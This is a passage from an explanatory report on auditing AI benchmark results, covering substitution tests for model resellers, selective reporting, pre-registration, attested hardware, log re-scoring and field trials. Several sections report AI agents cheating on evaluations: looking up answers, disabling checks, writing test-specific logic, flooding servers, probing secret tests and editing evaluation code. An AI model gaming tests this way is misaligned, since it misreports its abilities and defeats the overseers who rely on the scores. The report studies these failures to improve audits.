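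A flag shows that an interface's replies differ from those of Meta's published weights, but not why. The provider might have compressed the model or made a software error. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and its interfaces passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and others can repeat the comparison because the code is public.

A provider that expects an audit can defeat the test. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of replies came from a compressed substitute, the test did no better than chance. A provider could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. The test can also raise a false alarm when the same model runs on different software.

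A newer test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), takes one reply per prompt from the interface and typically 100 from the auditor's own copy of the model, then checks whether the interface's replies have evenly spread ranks when ranked among the copy's. The auditor still needs a copy, so with a closed model they can only compare two interfaces, such as the one the developer provided for the evaluation and the one customers use.

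Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 papers, and tested eight models on each of three services. They identified models mainly by fingerprinting, which compares replies to chosen questions with the typical replies of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases the replies matched a different model from the one the service claimed to provide, and in three more they were unusually far from the claimed model's typical replies.

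Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates on six interfaces they set up themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of genuine samples and missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, fewer than one of the 24 cases should fail by chance on average, so most of the 11 failures probably reflect real differences. The measured error rates may be too low, though, because the three substitutions imitated ones that fingerprinting had already found.

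Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. On one service, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed fingerprinting and, on mathematics and science questions, Model Equality Testing, though it failed the latter on harmful requests. It answered only about 37% of medical questions correctly, against 84% through Google's own interface, and Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. Similar scores do not prove that two models are the same either. On another service, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini scored within two points of it on science questions but 11 points lower on competition mathematics.

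These results concern resellers, which save money by substituting cheaper models. They are not evidence that developers do the same in their own evaluations, but they give an auditor a reason to re-run a test only through an official interface.

### The best of five runs

Even a perfect proof of one run does not rule out selective reporting. The developer could prove that the named model solved 280 of the 400 tasks in an unedited run, but it may have run the test five times and proved only the best result.

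If scores vary from run to run in a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, reporting only the best of five runs would therefore overstate the mean by about 2.3 points. Reporting the best of ten would overstate it by 3.1 points, and the best of 50 by 4.5.

On a 400-task test, a gain of 2.3 points is about nine tasks, more than the hypothetical developer's eight-task lead over its rival. The repeat run in the previous section implies a smaller standard deviation for that model, about 1.1 points, which would make the gain about five tasks. The gain would probably be larger if the developer also varied the prompts or the model between runs.

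### The dispute over LMArena

Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, which made selective reporting a public issue. To measure the effect of selective reporting, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model as separate entries in March 2025. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

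In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the identical copies' scores do not really differ because their margins of error overlap. This is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this random variation.

The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. LMArena has an interest in a low figure, but its criticism is sound, so neither simulated figure is a reliable estimate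 of the real gain.

New votes remove the luck from the released model's score, so LMArena marks early scores as preliminary. It first planned to use this label only when a company had tested more than ten variants at once, and to keep it until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

But the other scores remain private. Willison complained that LMArena had ignored this point in its first reply, and said the hidden scores would help people judge how well companies were building useful models. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is part of what a good benchmark should do. That is reasonable if votes reflect what users need, but a company that chooses among 27 variants may also be selecting the one with the most appealing style.

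A fixed benchmark receives no new votes, so the nearest equivalent is for the auditor to re-run the chosen version once, because luck in the earlier runs does not carry over to a new run.

### Registering runs in advance

A developer can make omitted runs visible by registering its runs before they start. It would give an outside registry the hashes of the model, tasks, harness and settings, the number of runs it plans, and the rule for combining their scores. The registry would number each run as it starts, and the developer would later have to account for every number with a score or an explanation, such as a server failure. If the developer registered five runs and reported their average, it could not raise its score by picking the best run, and the standard deviation would fall from 2 points for a single run to about 0.9 for the average.

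Registration cannot stop a developer from practising privately on public tasks. If the developer practises five times and then registers one run of the same system, a lucky practice run does not raise the registered score. But practice may let the developer tune the system to those tasks, and only testing on unseen tasks would reveal this.

A developer could also register many variants and advertise only the best, so the registry has to be public and permanent. For LMArena, Singh and colleagues propose an additional limit on private variants, for example three per company at a time.

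Attested hardware can enforce registration if an outside party keeps the tasks secret and releases them only to an enclave. The enclaves in *Attestable Audits* keep no memory between sessions, so the registry has to count the runs. An operator could stop a run that was going badly, but the registry would then show a run number with no score.

### Whether proof can replace trust in an auditor

Anyone can check a technical proof, so nobody has to take a developer's word that it did not edit a log, or an auditor's word that the weights were the right ones. This would be especially useful where the auditor depends on the developer for fees or access.

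The opposing view is that proof only moves trust elsewhere. Cai and colleagues say that attested hardware replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware maker's integrity. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the cloud service. Researchers have broken into such systems, for example by inferring secrets from how a chip behaves while it runs. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make the score harder to fake, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a hardware maker, but some kinds require a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret numbers and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

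Moving trust from the developer to a chip maker can still be worthwhile, because the chip maker usually has less to gain from a high benchmark score and forging an attestation is much harder than editing a text file. For the invented software test, hashes, a witnessed log and registered runs would take little work and rule out most later changes. An enclave would be worth the extra trouble if the auditor suspected that the developer had swapped the model, or if the tasks had to stay secret.

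But none of these methods removes the need to trust whoever wrote the test. South and colleagues accept that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn of "well-attested irrelevance". If the Princeton team had run CORE-Bench in an enclave, the chip would have signed the score of 42% even though the grader had marked correct answers wrong.

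## Reading the logs and re-scoring the results

A score can be wrong even when the log is genuine. Automated graders usually check only the final submission, so they can pass an agent that copied the answer and fail one that solved the task in an unexpected way. In log analysis, an auditor reads the record of the whole run to find these errors and re-score the affected results.

### What a complete log contains

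Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent had before it acted, including the task, its constraints and the available tools. The execution is every step of the run, including the model's reasoning, its commands, and the results or error messages returned. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, the rules it applied and its decision, because the grading is often at fault.

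The parts an auditor needs depend on the question.

| Question | Parts of the log needed |
|---|---|
| Did the agent take a shortcut? | All instructions and constraints, the model's reasoning, every action |
| Did the grader decide correctly? | The submission, the tests or answer key, the grading rules, the decision |
| Did the agent run out of budget? | The reason the run stopped and the last few steps |
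| Did the model refuse the task? | Its reasoning and final messages |
| Do runs with a certain behaviour succeed more often? | The actions and the result of every run |

An auditor needs the full instructions to tell whether an agent that looked something up online broke a rule or used a permitted method.

Researchers at AISI found that the grader in a cybersecurity test had counted refusals as failures. Some models had refused outright, while others had stopped working on the task without explanation. The score therefore understated what the models could do. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), Wynne and Ududec of AISI add that a pass rate alone does not show whether the agent would solve more tasks with more engineering effort.

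### Four principles for log analysis

Several people who read the same thousand-step log and ask only whether the agent cheated may well disagree. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for getting more reliable answers.

The auditor should first choose a validity target (capability, performance in real use, or safety), because that choice determines which mistakes matter most. An auditor looking for agents that deleted a database can expect few cases and check every alarm by hand, so false alarms do little harm, but a missed case could be serious. An auditor estimating how much shortcuts inflated a score has to control both kinds of mistake, because false alarms push the corrected score down and missed cases leave it too high.

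The next principle is to confirm that the log contains everything needed to answer that question. Kirgis and colleagues say missing context is the most common obstacle.

The auditor then needs a reliable label for each log, such as "shortcut" or "no shortcut". The auditor writes a rubric for these labels, starting with a broad question and narrowing it to specific conditions after reading examples. People should then label a set of logs that were not used to write the rubric. If an AI model does most of the labelling, the auditor can compare its labels with the human ones to measure its precision (the share of its flags that are right) and its recall (the share of real cases that it flags).

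Finally, the auditor compares the labels with the outcomes, starting with how often the behaviour occurs among passes and among failures. If almost all the shortcuts occurred in failed runs, they did little to inflate the score. The auditor can also divide the success rate of runs with the behaviour by that of runs without it, but a high ratio does not prove that the behaviour caused the success. Agents that write their own tests might succeed more often only because they tend to write them on easier tasks. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

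### Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test from the company Sierra. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow the airline's written policy while looking up and changing bookings. The study used 50 tasks and 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The score was pass^5, the probability that an agent solves a task on all five of five independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would score only about 3% on pass^5. The study estimated pass^5 with this formula:

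pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

Here T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs on task i, cᵢ is the number that succeeded, and C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of n. The fraction is the share of sets of five runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeded in seven of eight runs, the task contributes 21/56, or 0.375. A task with exactly five runs contributes 1 if all five succeeded and 0 otherwise.

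To find faulty tasks, the researchers first looked for ones that agents solved less than 5% of the time and that the more capable agents failed relatively often. The researchers used these tasks to help write a rubric. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read logs of failed runs together with the policy and the answer key, and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers checked the results by hand.

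The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, including one where the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. When they removed the 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

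The score nearly doubled because removing the faulty tasks halved the number of tasks but barely changed the number of successes. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 reliably solved tasks, and 40.0% over 25 tasks is equivalent to 10, so the faulty tasks had contributed the equivalent of only 0.4 of a solved task.

The 40.0% is a better estimate of how the agents perform on sound tasks, but it does not show how they would have done on the other 25 if they had been repaired. The correction was also unlikely to lower the score, because the rubric applied only to failed runs. It could not detect tasks that agents passed without deserving to, such as the airline booking tasks they passed by doing nothing.

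Kirgis and colleagues then used the logs to ask how the agents might behave with real customers. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy forbids. Although Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The ratio is rough because there were so few tasks, but the difference would matter to an airline.

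### Passes that agents did not earn

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has looked for undeserved passes in its own evaluations. It distinguishes solution contamination, in which the model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. Some models searched the internet for walkthroughs of cybersecurity challenges. Others crashed a server with a flood of requests when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability. On coding tests, models looked up later versions of the code, disabled checks or added logic that worked only for the tests.

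CAISI had too many logs for people to read, so it used AI reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and does not count, and an "other" category for anything new. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This makes the reported cases fairly trustworthy, but it does not show how many cases the AI reviewers missed. The logs came from evaluations run for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts, so the cheating rates on different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

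Even a few undeserved passes can considerably change a result such as METR's estimate of an AI agent's time horizon. METR measures how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves six runs of each task, or about 1,000 runs. METR flags suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any re-scoring.

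Automated scoring initially gave GPT-5.4 a time horizon of about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found the model had used shortcuts in some of its successes, and that excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

METR's tests have also had errors that made scores too low. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug in HCAST, one of the task sets METR uses, led METR to underestimate the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. An auditor who reads only the logs of successful runs would miss such an error.

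### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR could not settle on a single corrected figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as any attempt to improve the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

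METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. Counting the attempts as successes measures how well the model can get the score, honestly or not.

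METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. This conclusion therefore depends partly on the developer's own scores.

METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An auditor should therefore check whether the task clearly prohibited the shortcut. Closing the loophole and re-running the affected tasks would be better, because it would directly show whether the model can solve them without the shortcut.

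### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

Careful checking before a benchmark's release does not catch every broken task. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers checked the tasks, with three reviewing each one separately. Epoch AI still estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI also found serious problems with it and encouraged developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

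OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before looking at the AI analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

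The faults could raise or lower scores. Some tests required details that the instructions did not mention, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading, so correct work could fail. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers considered inadequate checking the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. An auditor who relied on AI agents alone might therefore underestimate how many passes were undeserved.

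Models must have passed many of the broken tasks. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound. Even a model that solved all 482 must have passed about 105 broken tasks to reach that rate. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so they probably don't account for all of these passes. The model may also have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or reproduced the published solution from its training data.

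OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because its models compete on SWE-bench Pro, although it did not create the benchmark. The outside reviewers make the findings more credible, but OpenAI chose and trained them. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so any broken ones among the other 445 would raise the total number of broken tasks.

Epoch AI, by contrast, audited its own FrontierMath benchmark, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version in June after Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. The admission is credible because Epoch AI had little to gain by exaggerating the faults in its own work, but outsiders would still need to check the new version.

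All the models scored higher on the corrected FrontierMath, but their ranking stayed similar. The errors therefore undermined claims about how many problems a model could solve more than they undermined claims about which model was better.

This will not always be the case. Sánchez found a question about financial documents whose answer key required a detail the question did not ask for. Models from three of the six companies happened to include the detail in some of their answers, and the others never did. The faulty key created a difference between the companies, which disappeared when Sánchez corrected the key.

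### Re-scoring the invented test from a sample

In the invented example, the grader passed 280 of 400 submissions. Suppose the auditor has time to read 160 logs and randomly selects 100 from the passes and 60 from the 120 failures. Eight of the 100 passes used shortcuts, and six of the 60 failures were correct repairs that the tests rejected. These figures are also invented.

If the unread logs are similar, 92% of the passes are genuine and 10% of the failures should have passed:

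280 × 0.92 = 257.6

120 × 0.10 = 12

(257.6 + 12) / 400 = 0.674

The corrected score is therefore 67.4%, or about 270 tasks. The auditor must calculate the passes and failures separately. Dividing the 98 genuine successes by the 160 logs would give 61%, which is too low because failures make up a larger share of the sample than of the test.

To find the margin of error, the auditor calculates the variance of each sampled rate, multiplies it by the square of that group's share of the test, and adds the results:

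0.7² × (0.08 × 0.92 / 100) + 0.3² × (0.10 × 0.90 / 60) = 0.000496

The square root is 0.0223, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.4 points. This calculation assumes an unlimited supply of logs, but the auditor has already read 36% of the passes and half of the failures, and there is no sampling uncertainty about those. A finite-population correction multiplies each term under the square root by the share of logs still unread, 0.643 for the passes and 0.5 for the failures. This reduces the margin to 3.4 points.

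The smaller margin applies to claims about these 400 submissions. For claims about other tasks of the same kind, the margin must also account for the chance that these 400 were unusually easy or hard. Adding 0.674 × 0.326 / 400 to the corrected variance raises the margin to 5.7 points.

The estimate is above the buyers' limit of 65%, but its 3.4-point margin of error reaches down to 64%, so the auditor cannot yet rule out an error large enough to matter to the buyers. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passes. If the auditor read another 100 of them and found shortcuts at the same rate, the margin would fall to 2.1 points and the low end would rise to just above 65%.

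The auditor also has to decide what the corrected figure applies to. The written grading rule counts a task as solved if the tests pass, so a shortcut that passes them satisfies the rule. The developer's count of 280 is therefore correct but a poor measure of how many bugs the model repaired. The auditor can confirm the count and report 67.4% beside it as the estimate of genuine repairs.

As with Sol, the result depends on how the auditor treats the shortcuts. Discarding them would give 71.4%, and counting them as successes would give 73.0%. These results are much closer together than METR's because a simple percentage gives every task equal weight, while METR's estimate depends heavily on the few longest tasks.

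Shortcuts could still exist even if none turned up in the sampled logs. If 3% of passes involved shortcuts, 100 randomly chosen logs would all be clean about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). The usual conclusion from 100 clean logs is therefore that the rate is probably no higher than about 3%. Smaller samples give much weaker assurance. Sánchez checked 25 answers that the grader had passed and found no mistakes, but the true error rate could still have been as high as roughly 13%.

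The invented example has only 280 passes, so 100 clean logs would limit the number of shortcuts to about six. Six shortcuts would still reduce the developer's eight-task lead over its rival to two. The auditor would also need to read the rival's logs, because its 272 passes may include shortcuts too.

These margins cover only sampling error, not mistakes by readers who misjudge a log or miss a clever shortcut. Sánchez reduced one source of bias by fixing the sampling plan in advance and reviewing the answers without knowing which model had written them or how the grader had scored them. An auditor can do the same, but the model's name is harder to hide in a long log, and readers looking for shortcuts can often guess the grader's verdict.

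### Objections to log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections. One is that developers should simply build better benchmarks, since nobody would need to read the logs of a sound test. They reply that even careful designers cannot foresee every shortcut, and that more capable agents will find new ones. This reply is convincing for long tasks with many tools. Agents have changed the code meant to evaluate them, and web-browsing agents have found and copied a benchmark's published answers.

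The reply is weaker for short questions with fixed answers. A mathematician could find a wrong answer key in FrontierMath by checking the problem, without reading any model's attempt. Better design can also remove a shortcut once someone has found it. Epoch AI, for instance, deletes the later history of each code repository and blocks network access so that models cannot look up the human solution. Log analysis is still useful for checking that the fix worked.

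Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds in an unexpected way has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and an agent that succeeds because of a quirk of the test may fail after a small change. Their answer clearly applies to a model that reads the hidden tests, because a company with an unsolved bug has no hidden tests for the model to read.

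It applies less clearly to shortcuts that would work in real life. Most companies would be happy for an agent to use a fix it found online. An attacker who wants to take a website offline may not care whether the agent exploited a subtle flaw or flooded the server with requests. Whether such a pass counts depends on the claim. It should not count as evidence that the model can repair unfamiliar code or exploit a particular flaw, but it may support a claim that the agent achieves the user's goal.

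The last objection is that people cannot read every log, so evaluators will use AI judges that make the same kinds of mistakes as the original graders. Checking those judges would require more judges, and all of this costs money that could pay for more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specified behaviour in a log is much easier than doing a long task. They also claim that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs, but they do not measure this.

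The researchers' own results support a limited use of AI judges. Their manual review of τ-Bench Airline found 25 faulty tasks. GPT-5 flagged 23 of these but also 12 sound tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 and nine sound tasks. Accepting every flag would have meant discarding many sound tasks. Human reviewers do not always agree either. A team at Amazon disagreed with the researchers on nine of the 50 tasks.

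False alarms become a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, or 48%. Suppose a judge with the same error rates read the 280 passes in the invented example, of which about 22 used shortcuts. It would find about 20 of them but also flag about 124 of the 258 honest passes, so only 14% of its flags would be right, compared with 66% on τ-Bench. Its error rates may also be higher or lower when it looks for shortcuts instead of faulty tasks, so its precision on one benchmark is a poor guide to its precision on another.

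An AI judge can still save work if people make the final decisions. Here they would read 144 logs instead of 280 and still find most of the shortcuts. CAISI also argues for using AI tools, because occasional spot checks can miss rare cheating. But people should also read a random sample of the logs the judge did not flag, to estimate how many shortcuts it missed. This is especially important if the judge comes from the same model family as the agent, because it may share the agent's blind spots.

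## Designing a field study to test a score against real outcomes

A field study can show a buyer how many of the hypothetical model's fixes the buyer's engineers would merge, but only if the researchers choose the outcome, the comparison and the number of cases well before they start.

### Choosing the field outcome

The right field outcome depends on the decision the score will inform. A company that wants an agent to clear a backlog of bugs needs to know how many fixes its engineers will merge. If the company wants to save labour instead, it needs to know how many hours its engineers spend, including time spent checking the agent's work. An agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

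The choice of outcome can change a study's conclusion. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that after firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, but the rate at which firms completed whole features showed no statistically significant change. The average wait between submitting a code change and merging it grew by 49%. Researchers who measured only lines of code would have reported a large gain, although the firms' customers might not have noticed any.

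Researchers also have to measure the outcome without the benchmark's own grader. In the invented example, eight of the 100 passes the auditor sampled had used shortcuts. If researchers accepted every fix that passed the same tests, they would count those eight as successes again, and agreement between the field study and the score would not be evidence that the score is accurate. The people who judge the fixes also should not see the grader's results.

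Before they collect data, researchers should name one primary outcome and the smallest effect that would matter in practice, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. Otherwise they can search many outcomes for a favourable result. If an AI tool has no effect and a team tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level, the team has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect.

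The list of tasks should also be fixed in advance. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that AI can increase the amount of code or the number of completed tasks without more work getting done, because code can be wordier and people can split one task into several. This is a concern even in large randomised trials. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three trials with 4,867 developers, in which those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. Random assignment gives good evidence that the assistant caused the increase, but the count alone cannot show whether the tasks had become smaller or the code worse.

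For the invented model, a suitable outcome might be that an engineer merges the fix within two weeks and nobody reverts it in the following month. The company would apply this criterion to a list of bugs it drew up before the study began.

### Five designs

| Design | What it can calibrate | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review by the people who would have to accept the work | The share of passing and failing answers that they would accept | Reviewers may recognise AI work, and they do not have to live with their decisions | Low to moderate: expert reading time |
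| Random assignment of tasks or people to work with or without AI | The change in time or quality that access to AI causes | People who dislike working without AI stay away or hold tasks back | High: skilled people's working time |
| Phased introduction across teams or firms | The effect on a whole organisation's output | Early adopters differ from late ones, and other changes happen at the same time | Low if records exist, but results take months |
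| Silent running beside people who never see the output | The unaided system's success on real cases as they arrive | Nobody reacts to the output, and the human answer used for comparison may be wrong | Moderate: computing and review |
| Usage and incident records | Patterns of use and rare failures | No comparison without AI, and unnoticed failures go unrecorded | Low |

Blind review stays closest to the benchmark, because reviewers can judge the same answers that the grader scored. METR did this when it showed SWE-bench solutions to maintainers. The sample should include failed answers, since engineers may accept some fixes that the tests rejected. It should also include fixes written by people, because a 50% acceptance rate for the model is a much weaker result if engineers accept 95% of their colleagues' fixes than if they accept 60%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled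 Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the answers, using graders who have no other role in the study and reporting how well the graders agree.

Random assignment is the most reliable way to find out what access to AI changes, but researchers must decide whether to randomise tasks, people or whole teams. If engineers with AI share their code and tips with colleagues who are supposed to work without it, both groups improve and the measured difference shrinks. Randomising whole teams limits this but requires a larger study. Researchers also have to track who actually used AI, because anyone in the comparison group can open a chatbot. The 2026 guidelines advise comparing the groups as assigned, regardless of who used AI, and analysing actual use only as a secondary check.

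Companies often introduce a tool gradually. Chen and Stratton used this to compare the change in firms that had adopted a tool with the change over the same period in firms that had not yet adopted it, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. The method removes the effect of trends shared by all the firms, such as a general slump in hiring. But the firms chose when to adopt, so a firm that bought agents while reorganising its engineering department could show gains that the agents did not cause. A company that controls its own introduction can avoid much of this problem by randomising the order in which its teams get the tool.

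In silent running, the agent would attempt every new bug report while engineers fixed the same bugs as usual, without seeing its attempts. Reviewers would later judge both sets of fixes. This design suits a score for an unaided agent particularly well. The bugs are new, so the model cannot have memorised the fixes, and nobody picked them for being easy to grade. The design does not test whether a busy engineer would catch a bad fix or merge it.

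Usage records are extensive and cheap to collect, but researchers have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate this and warns that its estimates are an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different. METR (2026) gives a similar warning about its analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Incident records are more useful for rare failures. If an agent deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks, there is only a 4% chance that this will happen during a 400-task trial.

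Researchers can combine designs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes model testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and field testing with users in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Testing one application in all three ways can show whether the failures that experts provoke also occur in ordinary use. A company could also run an agent silently for a month, then pay for a randomised trial only if the agent did well enough to justify the expense.

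### METR's first developer trial

METR has tried random assignment twice, and its experience shows both what the design can reveal and how it can fail. Becker and colleagues ran the first trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers. The developers worked on open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects had an average of 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for accepting changes. Each task went through the same steps:

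1. The developer described a real task from the project, and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.
3. If so, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developer submitted the work for the project's normal review, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

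The outcome was the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. In the raw figures, tasks took 34% longer with AI. However, the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI group, judging by the forecasts made beforehand. After adjusting for difficulty, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%.

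The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with forecasts that correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. A survey of them would therefore have reported a speedup, even though the trial found a slowdown.

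The trial had good safeguards. Because developers defined each task before the coin flip, AI could not inflate the number of tasks. The projects' own reviewers decided whether the work was good enough, so developers could not easily save time by lowering their standards. The researchers used screen recordings to check compliance and found three breaches in 54 recordings. Developers chose not to use AI in 16.4% of the labelled recordings where it was allowed, so the 19% is the effect of allowing AI, not of using it every time.

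But the result may not extend beyond the setting studied. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of the code. They say that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code could well be faster with AI. The evidence for the slowdown is also limited, because the lower end of the interval is close to zero. A rough calculation from the interval gives a p-value of about 0.03, while the 2026 guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI. By that standard, the slowdown is suggestive but not established, even for those early-2025 tools.

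The trial was expensive for its size. Paying developers $150 an hour for 246 tasks averaging two hours each would cost about $74,000, not counting the researchers' own work.

### Why METR distrusts its later data

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reports separate results for returning and new developers.

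| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both later intervals include zero. METR also considers the data an unreliable guide to the real effect, because many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most were probably missing. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some stayed out of the study. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

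Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so it saves 23% overall. If the developer withholds those 40, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. The coin flip cannot correct this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit.

Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandoned the hardest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and had trouble saying how long the original task had taken. Others produced work of a different quality with AI, such as writing more or less documentation. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably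 made people less willing to give up their tools.

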